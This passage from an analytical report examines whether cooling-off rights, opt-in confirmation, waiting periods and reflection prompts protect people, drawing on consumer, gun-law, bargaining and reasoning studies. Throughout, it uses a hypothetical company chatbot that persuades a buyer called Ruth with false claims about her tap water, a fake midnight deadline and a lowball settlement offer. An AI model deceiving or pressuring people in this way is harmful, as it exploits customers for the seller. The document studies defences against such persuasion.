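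### Whether few cancellations mean better selling

The right to cancel can work even if nobody uses it. If sellers know that customers they bully will cancel, they may stop bullying, and cancellations would then be rare. The FTC heard some evidence for this in 1971. The president of the Maryland Consumers Association said it had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect the year before, and officials in other states reported sudden drops in complaints.

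According to other testimony, however, buyers had tried to cancel within three business days in only seven of the 68 complaints about doorstep sales that the Michigan Consumer Council had handled. Sovern finds the success story implausible, because dishonest sellers are unlikely to fear something that almost never happens. This objection is not conclusive, since the right to cancel can deter sellers even if buyers don't use it. But sellers have to believe that buyers would use it, and a seller who has watched hundreds of customers do nothing has little reason to believe that.

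Recent figures from Australia make the success story harder to accept. Buyers there have ten business days to cancel an unsolicited sale. The ACCC, the national competition and consumer regulator, summarises its July 2026 review of such sales in *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*. In the review, about 40 percent of people who had bought from an unsolicited seller in the previous two years had regretted it, and two-thirds of respondents had felt pressured. Only 63 percent of the salespeople had told buyers about the right to cancel, as the law requires. The right has plainly not put an end to high-pressure selling, although there is no comparison group to show how much worse selling would be without it. Some buyers also probably regretted the purchase too late to cancel, since more than 60 percent had problems with it, and a badly installed solar panel may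 not fail within ten business days.

Settling the question would take data on regret and pressure as well as cancellations, from places with and without the right. If sellers behave better because of the rule, complaints and reports of pressure should fall when a state introduces it, and fall further than in similar states that do not. If buyers just don't get around to cancelling, cancellations will be rare while regret stays high. Sovern suggests using telephone sales for such a comparison, since only some US states give people a right to cancel them. In the 1981 consumer study, 76.6 percent of telephone buyers were very satisfied in states with the right, against 69.6 percent elsewhere. The samples were small. People in states without such a law were also slightly more likely to believe that they could cancel, so it is doubtful that the law explains the difference.

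A regulator could test the inertia explanation more directly by telephoning a random half of buyers on the second day, reminding them of the right and offering to cancel on the spot. If many accepted, the low cancellation rate elsewhere would look like the result of inertia. If hardly anyone did, either the buyers were content or the effect of the sales talk had not yet worn off. A second call some months later could help to tell which.

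### Letting silence end the contract

If inertia is the problem, lawmakers could require opt-in confirmation, so that a buyer who does nothing is not bound. The idea is as old as the American cancellation rules. A model law that the National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970 would have freed people from any contract made away from the seller's premises unless they affirmed it in writing. In *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison proposes a modern version in which the buyer would confirm 24 to 48 hours after signing and the seller could not contact the buyer in the meantime.

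Harrison and his Deakin colleague Josh Newton compared the two rules in 2016, in an online study that Consumer Action had commissioned. The fullest description is in WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report on unsolicited selling by Australian community legal centres. The researchers offered 759 people either $2 at once, or $1 plus a chance to win $25. The 240 who chose the gamble went at random into four groups of 60:

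| Group | What happened next | If the person did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | They received the gamble | They kept the gamble |
| Right to cancel | They had 48 hours to switch to the $2 | They kept the gamble |
| Opt-in, unprompted | They had 48 hours to email and confirm | They got the $2 |
| Opt-in, prompted | The provider emailed them to ask for confirmation | They got the $2 |

Nobody in the second group switched, and nobody in the third group confirmed. Two sets of 60 people had made the same choice and then done nothing, but they ended up with opposite results because their groups had different rules for what happened if they did nothing.

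The published summaries differ on the fourth group's results. WEstjustice reports that 30 percent confirmed the gamble, whereas Consumer Action's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) reports that 30 percent switched to the alternative, which implies that 70 percent confirmed. Either way, a single email raised confirmations from zero to at least 30 percent. But the provider sent the email, and Harrison's own proposal would forbid that contact. A reminder from a bank or a regulator might avoid this problem.

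The study can't show that cancellation rights don't work, though Consumer Action read it that way. No salesperson had pressed anyone into the gamble, so the right had no bad influence to undo, and people who keep what they freely chose may be happy with it. Zero cancellations out of 60 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent, which is within the range that real sellers report. The study does measure the harm that friction can do to people who were content with their choice. Opt-in confirmation did badly by that measure, since all 60 people in the unprompted group lost the option they had picked. But the stakes were only a dollar or two, and someone who wants a £960 water filter has more reason to send an email to confirm. WEstjustice accepts the limitation and recommends a narrow trial, starting with solar panels.

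Subscriptions provide evidence from a real market. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered more than a million readers of a European newspaper contracts that either renewed or ended automatically. Automatic renewal resembles a right to cancel because the contract continues if the customer does nothing. Many readers did stick with the default, and the renewing contracts benefited the newspaper in the short term. But they cut sign-ups by 35 percent and left the paper with 23 percent fewer subscribers after 20 months.

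Miller and colleagues conclude that most readers foresaw their own inertia and allowed for it. This weakens the idea that people sign up because they wrongly expect to cancel later. It also suggests that honest sellers might lose less from opt-in confirmation than they fear, since some customers will sign more readily if forgetting costs them nothing. But the readers were choosing a newspaper at their leisure, and a person with a salesperson in the living room may not consider that she could forget to cancel.

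Opt-in confirmation would also change salespeople's incentives. WEstjustice quotes research for the Australian regulator in which former door-to-door workers described a training formula called GIFTS, which stands for greed, indifference, fear of loss, "the Jones theory" (all the neighbours have signed) and a sense of urgency. Many of these workers were paid only commission. If a signature on the night no longer completed a sale, false urgency would gain them little, and WEstjustice expects they would become more like advertisers. They could still try to get compliance that lasts through the waiting period, and if the buyer had already signed, her wish to be consistent would help them.

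Australia has tried something close to this in one market. In 2016, after colleges had used hard selling to enrol students on publicly funded loans, the government began barring them from accepting a loan request until two business days after enrolment. This is strictly a waiting period, but here too a student who does nothing does not get the loan. WEstjustice says the rule filtered out unwilling students without stopping all enrolments, but gives no figures.

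In its 2026 review, the ACCC recommended replacing the ten-day right with opt-in confirmation for unsolicited sales. Buyers would have to confirm within a set period, separately from the sales conversation, before the seller could take payment. Consumer groups wanted a complete ban, and Consumer Action's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms* calls the decision a missed "golden opportunity". The ACCC replied that its version would preserve unsolicited selling for the minority who value it, which is an argument from selective protection. It also recommended a review within two years. If officials measure both regret and the sales that buyers wanted, before and after the change, they could answer most of the questions the older studies left open.

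### When the benefit is worth the cost

A rule for everyone burdens people who would have decided well without it. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, argue that such a rule is easiest to justify when it greatly helps those who make mistakes and costs everyone else little, an approach they call asymmetric paternalism. An earlier article by Camerer, which Consumer Affairs Victoria quotes, gives cooling-off periods as a model case, because the worst they do to a careful buyer is impose an unnecessary three-day wait. The condition for a worthwhile rule is

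pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here *p* is the share of people who would make a mistake without the rule, *B* is the rule's average benefit to each of them, and *C* is its average cost to each of the others. *I* is the cost of running the rule and ΔΠ is the change in sellers' profits, both per buyer.

In an invented example, 100 people each sign a contract for a water filter. Twenty have made a mistake and will each be £300 worse off if they keep it. The other 80 will each be £200 better off with the filter. Any rule costs £1 per contract in paperwork, and each satisfied buyer who keeps the filter loses £2 worth of time or effort. The seller loses £50 of profit on every sale that falls through. The table shows the totals under a right to cancel and under two guesses about opt-in confirmation.

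| Rule and response | Mistaken buyers save | Satisfied buyers lose | Paperwork | Lost profit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to cancel; 2 mistaken buyers cancel | £600 | £160 | £100 | £100 | +£240 |
| Opt-in; 16 mistaken and 8 satisfied buyers fail to confirm | £4,800 | £1,744 | £100 | £1,200 | +£1,756 |
| Opt-in; nobody confirms, as in the Deakin study | £6,000 | £16,000 | £100 | £5,000 | −£15,100 |

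For the right to cancel, *p* is 0.2, *B* is £30 (£600 shared among 20 people) and *C* is £2, so the condition gives £6 − £1.60 − £1 − £1, or £2.40 per buyer. The rule passes only because it costs so little. It still leaves 18 of the 20 mistaken buyers with a filter.

Opt-in confirmation does about seven times as much good if one satisfied buyer in ten forgets to confirm. If 16 mistaken buyers let the contract lapse, the rule stops being worthwhile once 16 of the 80 satisfied buyers also let theirs lapse. The case for the rule therefore depends mainly on how many people lose a purchase they wanted. The Deakin study is a poor guide to that number because its stakes were only a dollar or two.

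Passing the test shows only that a rule is better than no rule. Sovern mainly worries that legislators who have passed a right to cancel will believe they have dealt with hard selling and won't try anything stronger. With the invented numbers, a legislature that stopped at the right to cancel would gain £240 and forgo more than £1,500.

### The European right and its withdrawal button

The European Union has kept the right to cancel but extended the period and made it easier to cancel. Its Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives people 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from most contracts made at a distance or away from the seller's premises.

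| Where | Period | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal rule on home sales | 3 business days | The sale |
| Australia, unsolicited sales | 10 business days | The next business day after the agreement, or after the paperwork arrives for telephone sales |
| European Union, distance and off-premises contracts | 14 days | Delivery for goods, the contract for services |

When the cancellation period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Most of the American buyers in the 1981 study received their goods after their right to cancel had expired. In Europe the period starts on delivery, so someone who orders a kettle can try it before deciding whether to keep it. If a European trader fails to explain the right, the period is extended by up to 12 months, which gives sellers a reason to mention it.

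Under an amending directive of 2023, traders have had to provide an online withdrawal function since 19 June 2026 for contracts made through a website or app. Throughout the withdrawal period, the trader must display a button clearly labelled with words such as "withdraw from contract here". The buyer identifies the contract and presses a second button to confirm, and the trader must then acknowledge the withdrawal with its date and time. The function does not cover a paper contract signed at the door. When an AI agent makes an online purchase, a person may never see the button.

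Such a button makes cancelling easier and spares the buyer a conversation with the seller. It doesn't reduce the effects of ownership or the wish to be consistent, and a buyer who does nothing is still bound by the contract. If the button raised the number of mistaken buyers who cancel from two to six in the invented example, the net gain would rise from £240 to £1,240, still below the £1,756 for opt-in confirmation. But with the button, no satisfied buyer would lose a filter by forgetting to confirm. If 11 or more of the 80 satisfied buyers would have forgotten under opt-in confirmation, the button would be the better rule.

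## Waiting before acting: handgun purchases and rejected offers

Buyers with a right to cancel must act to undo a purchase, and few do. A waiting period comes before the act, so inertia leaves people uncommitted. The usual argument for waiting periods is that emotion subsides. This argument is most persuasive for irreversible acts, and its best-known test involves gun purchases.

### Handgun waiting periods

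Some US states make people wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and collecting it. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) gives three reasons why this might save lives. The buyer's rage or despair may pass before they collect the gun, they may lose the opportunity to use it, and some people whose motive is temporary may never buy one. As evidence that violent impulses can be brief, the paper cites research finding that domestic violence rose by 10 percent after the local American football team unexpectedly lost.

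They collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014, along with yearly deaths. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a wait at some point. The estimated effect is how much further gun deaths fell in states that introduced a wait than in states that changed nothing. In simplified form, the model is

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × waiting period + γ × background check + other controls

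The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. For gun homicides, β was −0.186, a fall of about 17 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 28 percent. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent, depending on the controls. In an average state, these declines amount to about 36 fewer gun homicides and 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year.

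The main threat to this inference is that states may adopt waiting periods when other things are changing too. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998, so those states did not choose the timing. They again estimated a 17 percent fall in gun homicides, along with a 6 percent fall in gun suicides. But the act also required background checks, so the estimate depends on separating the effects of two policies that often began together. Without adjustment for the checks, the estimated fall in gun homicides is about 10 percent and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

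Other tests gave mixed results. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that killers did not switch weapons and that violence was not falling in general. When Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend, the fall in gun homicides shrank to about 12 percent in the model with all the controls, and the fall in gun suicides almost vanished. Other suicides rose by about 5 percent in that model, a borderline significant increase. Gun homicides were also about 7 percent lower in the year before a waiting period began than in earlier years. This could be chance, or the decline could have already started.

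A later study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), did not reproduce the homicide result. It estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after each took effect. For waiting periods, it found that gun homicides fell by 1 percent, with a range from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. Gun suicides fell by 2 percent, with a range from a 9 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. The later time window probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Luca and colleagues still found a 17 percent reduction in homicides four or more years after adoption. A fall of between 5 and 13 percent would fit both studies.

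Reviewers have been more confident that waiting periods reduce gun suicides than gun homicides, although Luca and colleagues' results were weaker for suicide. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* concludes that waits may reduce gun suicides but that evidence of fewer gun homicides is limited. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, which examines Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait, cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. Even a small reduction would matter, because more than half of US suicides in 2020 involved a gun, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*.

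The researchers counted deaths and did not measure anger, so none of these figures shows that buyers calmed down. A wait also gives the police time to spot someone buying for a person who is barred from owning a gun.

If the emotional explanation is right, though, it also explains how the same wait for every buyer can selectively deter dangerous ones, since their motives tend to fade sooner. A collector who wants a pistol on Monday will still want it on Friday, whereas someone who wants to shoot a neighbour after an argument may not. But a few days' delay could matter a great deal to a woman who wants a gun because a former partner is threatening her.

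### Rejected offers

Bargaining experiments come closer to showing a change of mind. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts, but if she rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject very low offers.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students at Maastricht University play in pairs for €10. In half of the pairs, the responder answered as soon as she saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other half, she filled in the questionnaire before answering, which delayed her decision by about ten minutes.

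In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) used a longer delay and let the same people decide twice. They recruited 1,250 people online, mostly students. Proposers could offer either an equal split or 8:2 in their own favour. Responders learned only after answering that they would get an email 24 hours later with a chance to change their answer. One group played for cash and the other for lottery tickets worth €1 each on average, with six prizes of €500. The lottery was an affordable way to imitate high stakes.

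| Experiment | Offer to the responder | Delay | Accepted without or before the delay | Accepted after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel | €1 of €10 | 10 minutes | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel | €2 of €10 | 10 minutes | 16% | 75% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, cash | €2 of €10 | 24 hours | 57% | 61% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, lottery | 2 of 10 tickets | 24 hours | 72% | 79% |

The Maastricht effect is very large, but only 42 responders decided in each condition, and the percentages cover only those who received a low offer. For offers above €2, acceptance did not differ significantly. The content of the questionnaire, whether favourite colours, reasoning puzzles or social justice, also made no detectable difference. The break may therefore have mattered more than what people did during it, though the groups were too small to be sure.

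The online effect was much smaller. Among the 94 people who received the unequal cash offer, nine switched from rejecting to accepting and six switched the other way, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 112 in the lottery group, 11 switched to accepting and three to rejecting. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes are high. However, they tested only for a change in the direction they expected. In a two-sided test, the probability of getting a split at least this uneven by chance is about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker still. About 35 percent of those who first rejected the lottery offer changed their minds, compared with 23 percent of those who first rejected the cash, and with so few people that difference may be chance.

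When asked how they had felt while making their final decision, responders with the unequal offer still reported more anger and envy than those with the equal one. Nine of the 11 who came to accept the lottery offer explained that two tickets were better than none. One participant had first wanted to "pay player A back" but then decided by reasoning. The prize seems to have come to matter more to these people, even though the offer still annoyed them.

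The ten-minute delay in Maastricht may have had more effect than the day-long delay online because it came before responders gave any answer, like a waiting period. Online, responders had already answered and had to change their answer, as with a right to cancel. They may have kept to their first answer to be consistent, a possibility Oechssler and colleagues mention. But the experiments differed in other ways too. Even without a delay, 57 percent of responders accepted €2 online, compared with only 16 percent in Maastricht.

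### When a delay helps whoever made the offer

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to use delay as protection. The influence to resist was an unfair offer, and the delay made people more likely to accept it.

At Maastricht's acceptance rates, a proposer who offered €1 after a delay would keep €9 about two-thirds of the time, for an average of €6. Without the delay, the same offer would earn nothing, and the best choice was an equal split. Proposers knew in advance whether there would be a delay, and those who expected one made somewhat more offers of €0 or €1, although the difference narrowly missed significance. Responders did not earn less on average, because fewer of them went home with nothing. But Grimm and Mengel's students mostly had not learned that a delay makes low offers more profitable. A company that negotiates with thousands of customers would have time to learn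 this and could lower its offers.

The later decision may not be the better one. A responder who turns down €1 may have lost her temper, or she may have decided that punishing someone who tried to keep €9 is worth €1, and she might still think so a year later. Grimm and Mengel ask which decision is better but don't settle the question. They note that neuroscientists disagree about whether a brain region involved in self-control restrains an urge to reject unfair offers or an urge to accept them. The delay experiment fits the first view better, but it can't show that responders *should* accept, because a preference for fairness may be sincere even if anger makes people act on it.

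Organisations already use delay in this way. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often release bad news on a Friday afternoon, so that nobody can react until Monday. Suppose Ruth's water filter breaks and the company's chatbot offers her £50 to drop a claim for £400. If the law made her wait a day before answering, she might well accept an offer she would have refused on the spot. A rule that delayed only acceptance would be safer, because she could still say no at once. But the company could repeat its offer after she had calmed down.

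The impulsive answer is sometimes to accept. Oechssler and colleagues found that people who scored low on a short test of reflective thinking took a median of 56 seconds to reject the unequal offer when the payment was cash and 114 seconds when it was lottery tickets. In the lottery version, they accepted faster than they rejected. Whether a pause helps the person or the persuader therefore depends on which answer comes to mind first.

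### Sooner and later rewards

Waiting can also change decisions that don't involve anger. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, paid 122 online workers $20 to count zeros in tables of digits. The workers chose how to divide the tables between two one-hour work periods. A worker who did every table in the first period had 40 to count. Postponing tables usually increased the total, to as many as 60. The researchers varied when the workers saw these options and when they chose.

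| Group | Saw the options | Chose | Tables assigned to the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | At the start | At once | Comparison group |
| Waiting period | At the start | An hour later | 17% more |
| Idle hour first | After an hour | At once | No clear difference (3%) |
| Advance choice | At the start | At once, for work starting an hour later | About 40% of the waiting period's effect |

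Without a wait, 46 percent of choices put all the work in the first period, compared with 73 percent after a wait. An hour's wait made no clear difference if people didn't yet know the options. Imas and colleagues infer that the hour helped because people used it to think about the choice, rather than because time passed. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment can't rule out that the wait helped by letting a first reaction to the options fade, since people who didn't know the options had no such reaction during the hour.

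A second experiment, in a laboratory where participants couldn't talk to anyone, produced a 14 percent increase. Participants also took an unannounced test of reflective thinking, the same one Oechssler and colleagues had used, and those who had waited did no better on it. The wait seems to have improved the one decision people had in mind without making them more thoughtful in general.

The third experiment took place at a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for a bag of flour, worth one more bag for each day they kept it, up to five. Of those who could use the coupon immediately, 25 percent redeemed it on the first possible day for a single bag, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait a day before the same schedule began. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for everything in a working shop.

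Dai and Fishbach (2013) had already found, in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, that people made more patient choices if they learned of the decision a month ahead. But a month, unlike an hour in a closed laboratory, gives people plenty of time to hear new information or get used to waiting, as Imas and colleagues point out.

### The UK's 24-hour wait for crypto

People often buy cryptocurrency in excitement, and the UK now requires new customers to wait first. Under rules that Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), applied to cryptocurrency from October 2023, a firm must wait at least 24 hours after a new customer asks to invest before showing her any way to do so, such as a "buy now" button. She must then confirm that she wants to go ahead.

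The rule covers only a customer's first investment with each firm, so someone with an existing account can act on a tip at once. Firms may check the customer's identity and test her knowledge during the 24 hours, so the rule adds no delay if those steps take longer than a day. Crypto companies objected that the rule would make investing needlessly burdensome and drive customers offshore.

The FCA ran three experiments before proposing its package of rules for high-risk investments. They tested risk warnings, forms for classifying investors, and changes to the steps on an investment website, but not a day's wait. In the website experiment, reported in *Pausing, reading, and reflecting* (Farghly, Hayes and colleagues, 2022), participants used a mock crowdfunding site. A short summary of the risks improved their understanding and made them less likely to recommend such investments to friends.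 Adding boxes to tick or statements to type made no further difference.

The FCA's follow-up, *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), found that all the firms officials visited in a sample imposed the wait. However, several did not give customers a clear and equally prominent choice between continuing and leaving when it ended. Some let customers deposit money during the 24 hours without first explaining what it would cost to withdraw it. This undermines the rule, because a customer who has paid in and faces a fee to leave is already partly committed. The review does not report how many people dropped out, or whether those who did were glad they had.

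In an FCA survey reported by The Independent, 40 percent of respondents said they had regretted investing in a hyped product. But a one-day wait may not prevent this regret if many people feel it only when a coin's price collapses months later. To find out whether the wait helps, the FCA could have firms vary its length at random, then compare purchases and later regret. Instead, in June 2026, it removed stablecoins issued in the UK (tokens designed to hold a steady value) from the category of investments that requires the wait.

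### From anger to calm persuasion

None of these studies involved beliefs acquired through calm persuasion. The gun laws are meant for people in rage or despair, and the bargaining experiments involve people insulted by an offer. Conversational AI persuades largely by supplying facts and claims, so there may be little emotion for a delay to reduce. If a chatbot's influence on beliefs fades along any of the curves sketched earlier, between 83 and 97 percent of it would remain after 24 hours. Evidence about guns is therefore a poor reason to expect a day's delay to correct Ruth's beliefs about her water.

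Waiting periods for handguns could also deter dangerous purchases more than others, because the dangerous motives probably faded sooner. There is no comparable reason to expect false beliefs from a chatbot to fade sooner than true ones.

The evidence applies better when a chatbot appeals to emotion. It might tell Ruth that her tap water is harming her children and that the discount ends at midnight. Waiting would take her past the false deadline and perhaps the worst of the fear, provided the chatbot could not contact her in the meantime. Even here the support is indirect, given that the gun figures are disputed and responders still reported anger after 24 hours.

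The work of Imas and colleagues is the most relevant to someone who is already calm. Their participants were not upset, and an hour's wait still changed what they chose. But they had accurate information about a simple trade-off and only needed to think it through. A wait could help Ruth in the same way if she failed to add up what £40 a month comes to over two years, but probably not if she wrongly believed that the water is unsafe.

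## Thinking again: two-answer experiments and prompts before posting

A waiting period gives people time to think, but they may not use it, and thinking may not change their minds. Prompts and required explanations are meant to get people to use the time. Psychologists have studied whether thinking changes people's minds by asking them the same question twice, once in a hurry and once with time to think. People occasionally correct themselves, but these experiments mostly use questions that people can answer without looking anything up.

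### Fast and slow thinking

Most of this research starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast intuition ("System 1") and slower deliberation ("System 2"). Deliberation relies on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In the best-known version of the theory, intuition produces an answer first, and deliberation then corrects it if the person makes the effort.

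A standard example is a bat and a ball that together cost £1.10, where the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 pence. But then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so *x* is 0.05, and the ball costs 5 pence.

Asking someone to think again about this problem could work because the question contains everything they need to find the mistake. Ruth also has the information she needs to check the total cost of her filter, but not to check the chatbot's claims about her water.

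### Answering twice

If deliberation corrects intuition, people who end up with the right answer should often have started with the wrong one. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested this in four online experiments with 419 people. Some problems set a stereotype against the odds. For example, a group contains 995 engineers and five boxers, and a randomly picked member is strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer more likely. In others, participants judged whether a conclusion that was either believable but invalid or unbelievable but valid followed logically.

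In the strictest experiment, each problem went as follows:

1. The participant saw a pattern of four dots in a grid for two seconds and had to remember it, which kept working memory busy.
2. The problem appeared, and the participant had three seconds to choose an answer. This was about as long as people in an earlier test had needed just to read the problem and click.
3. The problem appeared again, and the participant could take as long as they liked over a final answer.

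The other experiments used only the deadline, only the dots, or only an instruction to answer quickly. The results were similar in all four experiments, and the table shows the averages.

| First answer | Final answer | Stereotype problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

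When the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 75 percent of the time on the stereotype problems and 88 percent on the logic problems. When people reconsidered, they corrected only 15 percent of wrong first answers on the stereotype problems and 11 percent on the logic problems, and they changed some right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 33 to 40 percent on the stereotype problems and from 46 to 48 percent on the logic problems.

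Each problem had only two possible answers, so some people could have been right at first by luck. Bago and De Neys argue against luck as the explanation because first answers were far more accurate on easier versions, where the stereotype and the numbers agreed. They conclude that people can grasp simple logic intuitively. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) questions that conclusion, citing evidence that people find it harder to tell valid from invalid arguments when their working memory is busy. Whichever view is right about where correct first answers come from, people rarely corrected a wrong first answer when they thought again.

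One reason may be that people saw nothing to correct. They were very confident in the answers they kept, even when those answers were wrong, and less confident in the ones they later changed. A reconsideration prompt may therefore work mainly on people who already have doubts, and Ruth may have none after 20 minutes of statistics about her water.

Telling people which answers they got wrong seems to help more. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024), participants solved an average of 2.7 out of eight problems designed to suggest a wrong answer. After learning which of their answers were wrong, they tried those problems again and raised their average to 3.9. They corrected about 23 percent of their errors, compared with the 11 to 15 percent above, although the problems and participants were different. The extra help came from someone who knew the answers and pointed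 out the mistakes. An "Are you sure?" message doesn't identify mistakes if it appears whether or not the person is wrong.

### True and false headlines

The same method has produced a more encouraging result with news. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), 1,012 Americans judged whether political headlines from social media accurately described real events. Each person saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favouring Democrats and Republicans. About 600 people answered twice, first within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, and then with unlimited time and no pattern. The rest answered once, with no time limit.

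After thinking again, people believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones. Few studies of friction have tested for this kind of selective protection. The researchers report the effect as a coefficient of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. If belief in true headlines stays the same, this means the odds of believing a false one fall by a factor of about 1.4. For example, if 30 percent of people believed a false headline at first, about 23 percent would believe it after thinking again. A separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines gave a slightly larger coefficient, 0.47.

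However, the second answers were no better overall than those of people who had answered once at their own pace. Thinking again corrected errors caused by rushing, but in some cases not all of them. People who had first given a hurried answer remained somewhat worse at telling true from false on neutral headlines and on political ones that went against their own party. They may have stuck to their first answers because they had already committed to them.

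A prompt should therefore help most when someone is rushing, such as a person about to share a headline after a glance. Ruth has already had as much time as she wanted. A headline is also much easier to judge than a chatbot's argument, because it makes one claim, usually without evidence, which a reader can compare with what she knows about politics. Bago and colleagues also warn that few of their participants initially believed the false headlines, so the sample may have lacked the people most easily fooled by misinformation.

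### Delays, training and written reasons

If a second look helps only sometimes, designers need to know how to make people use it well. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) compared the usual techniques in one experiment with 3,667 UK adults. They randomly assigned about 200 people to each of 18 conditions and gave everyone the same five reasoning questions, including the bat-and-ball problem. The table shows the conditions meant to encourage reflection that are most relevant to friction. The effect size is the difference from the control groups in standard deviations.

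| Technique | What participants did | Average score out of 5 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training | Tried three questions that illustrate common errors, read explanations and wrote a summary | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| Short training | Tried the same three questions and saw the correct answers | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Written justification | Explained each answer in at least one sentence | 2.5 | 0.19 |
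| Payment | Earned 20 pence for each correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| 20-second delay | Could not submit an answer for 20 seconds | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 10-second delay | Could not submit an answer for 10 seconds | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Instruction to use reason | Read that they should rely on reason instead of emotion | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Control groups | Answered without any of these | 2.2 | |

The delays had no measurable effect, even though people also saw an instruction to consider their answer carefully. The 10-second delay may have been too short to matter, since people in the control groups already took 17 to 19 seconds over a typical question. But the 20-second delay raised the typical time to 28 seconds, and scores still didn't improve. Isler and Yilmaz, whose own questions were not upsetting, point out that a longer delay might help when a question provokes strong emotion that needs time to subside,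 as with the rejected offers described earlier.

People required to write a reason got about 0.3 more of the five questions right than the control groups, but they typically spent six and a half minutes on them, compared with about a minute and a half. An earlier study by the same researchers found a larger benefit, but they also cite studies by others in which justification had no effect or made decisions worse.

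Written reasons may also come too late if the person has already answered. In another condition, the researchers asked people to answer each question within five seconds, though most took longer. They then had to wait ten seconds, explain their reasoning and answer again. Their average rose from 1.7 to 2.2, which only matched the control groups. This suggests that Ruth should write down her reasons before she decides, although the experiment did not directly compare giving reasons before and after answering.

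Training worked best, but it taught people to expect trick questions, and the test used trick questions much like those in the training. This doesn't show whether the benefit would carry over to a conversation about water quality, where the difficulty is a lack of facts. Training also gives people new information, so its success isn't evidence that reflection works by itself.

People instructed to use reason reported relying on it much more than the control groups did, by 0.93 standard deviations, but they answered no more questions correctly. A company that tested a prompt by asking users whether it had made them think could easily conclude that a useless prompt was working.

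### When more thought strengthens an argument

Research on persuasion raises the more serious worry that thinking about an argument can make people believe it more. In 1986 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means the mental effort someone puts into a message. People who make little effort follow the peripheral route, relying on cues such as how expert the speaker seems. People who make more effort follow the central route, examining the arguments and thinking of objections, and their attitude depends on how well the arguments hold up. More thought should therefore make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer.

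A "good" argument here is one that the listener finds convincing when she thinks about it, whether or not it is true. Conversational AI persuades largely by supplying many plausible factual claims, and Ruth can't easily tell which ones are false. If a prompt makes her go back over them, each one that still sounds right becomes another reason to believe that her water is unsafe. She could end up more certain than before and stay certain for longer.

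The closest test with AI is *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). In two experiments, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration (1,862 Americans) and on political teaching in schools (1,819). Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation, on the theory that having to reply would make them engage more with the arguments. A control group read or talked about board games.

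Persuasion typically moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. A conversation in which the AI argued its case was not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points. This is evidence against engagement making AI much more persuasive.

This study is weaker evidence against the worry about entrenchment. People can reply to a chatbot six times without thinking hard about what it said, and Argyle and colleagues note that other ways of encouraging elaboration might have more effect. They also kept the arguments similar across conditions, so they could not compare how scrutiny affects strong and weak arguments. They measured attitudes only immediately after the message or conversation, which means they did not test the prediction about durability.

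In the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, a larger share of the effect remained after a written message than after a conversation with the AI. Under the model, the opposite should have happened if the conversation involved more elaboration than reading did. This is only a hint, because the conversations also differed from the message in other ways, including how much information they contained.

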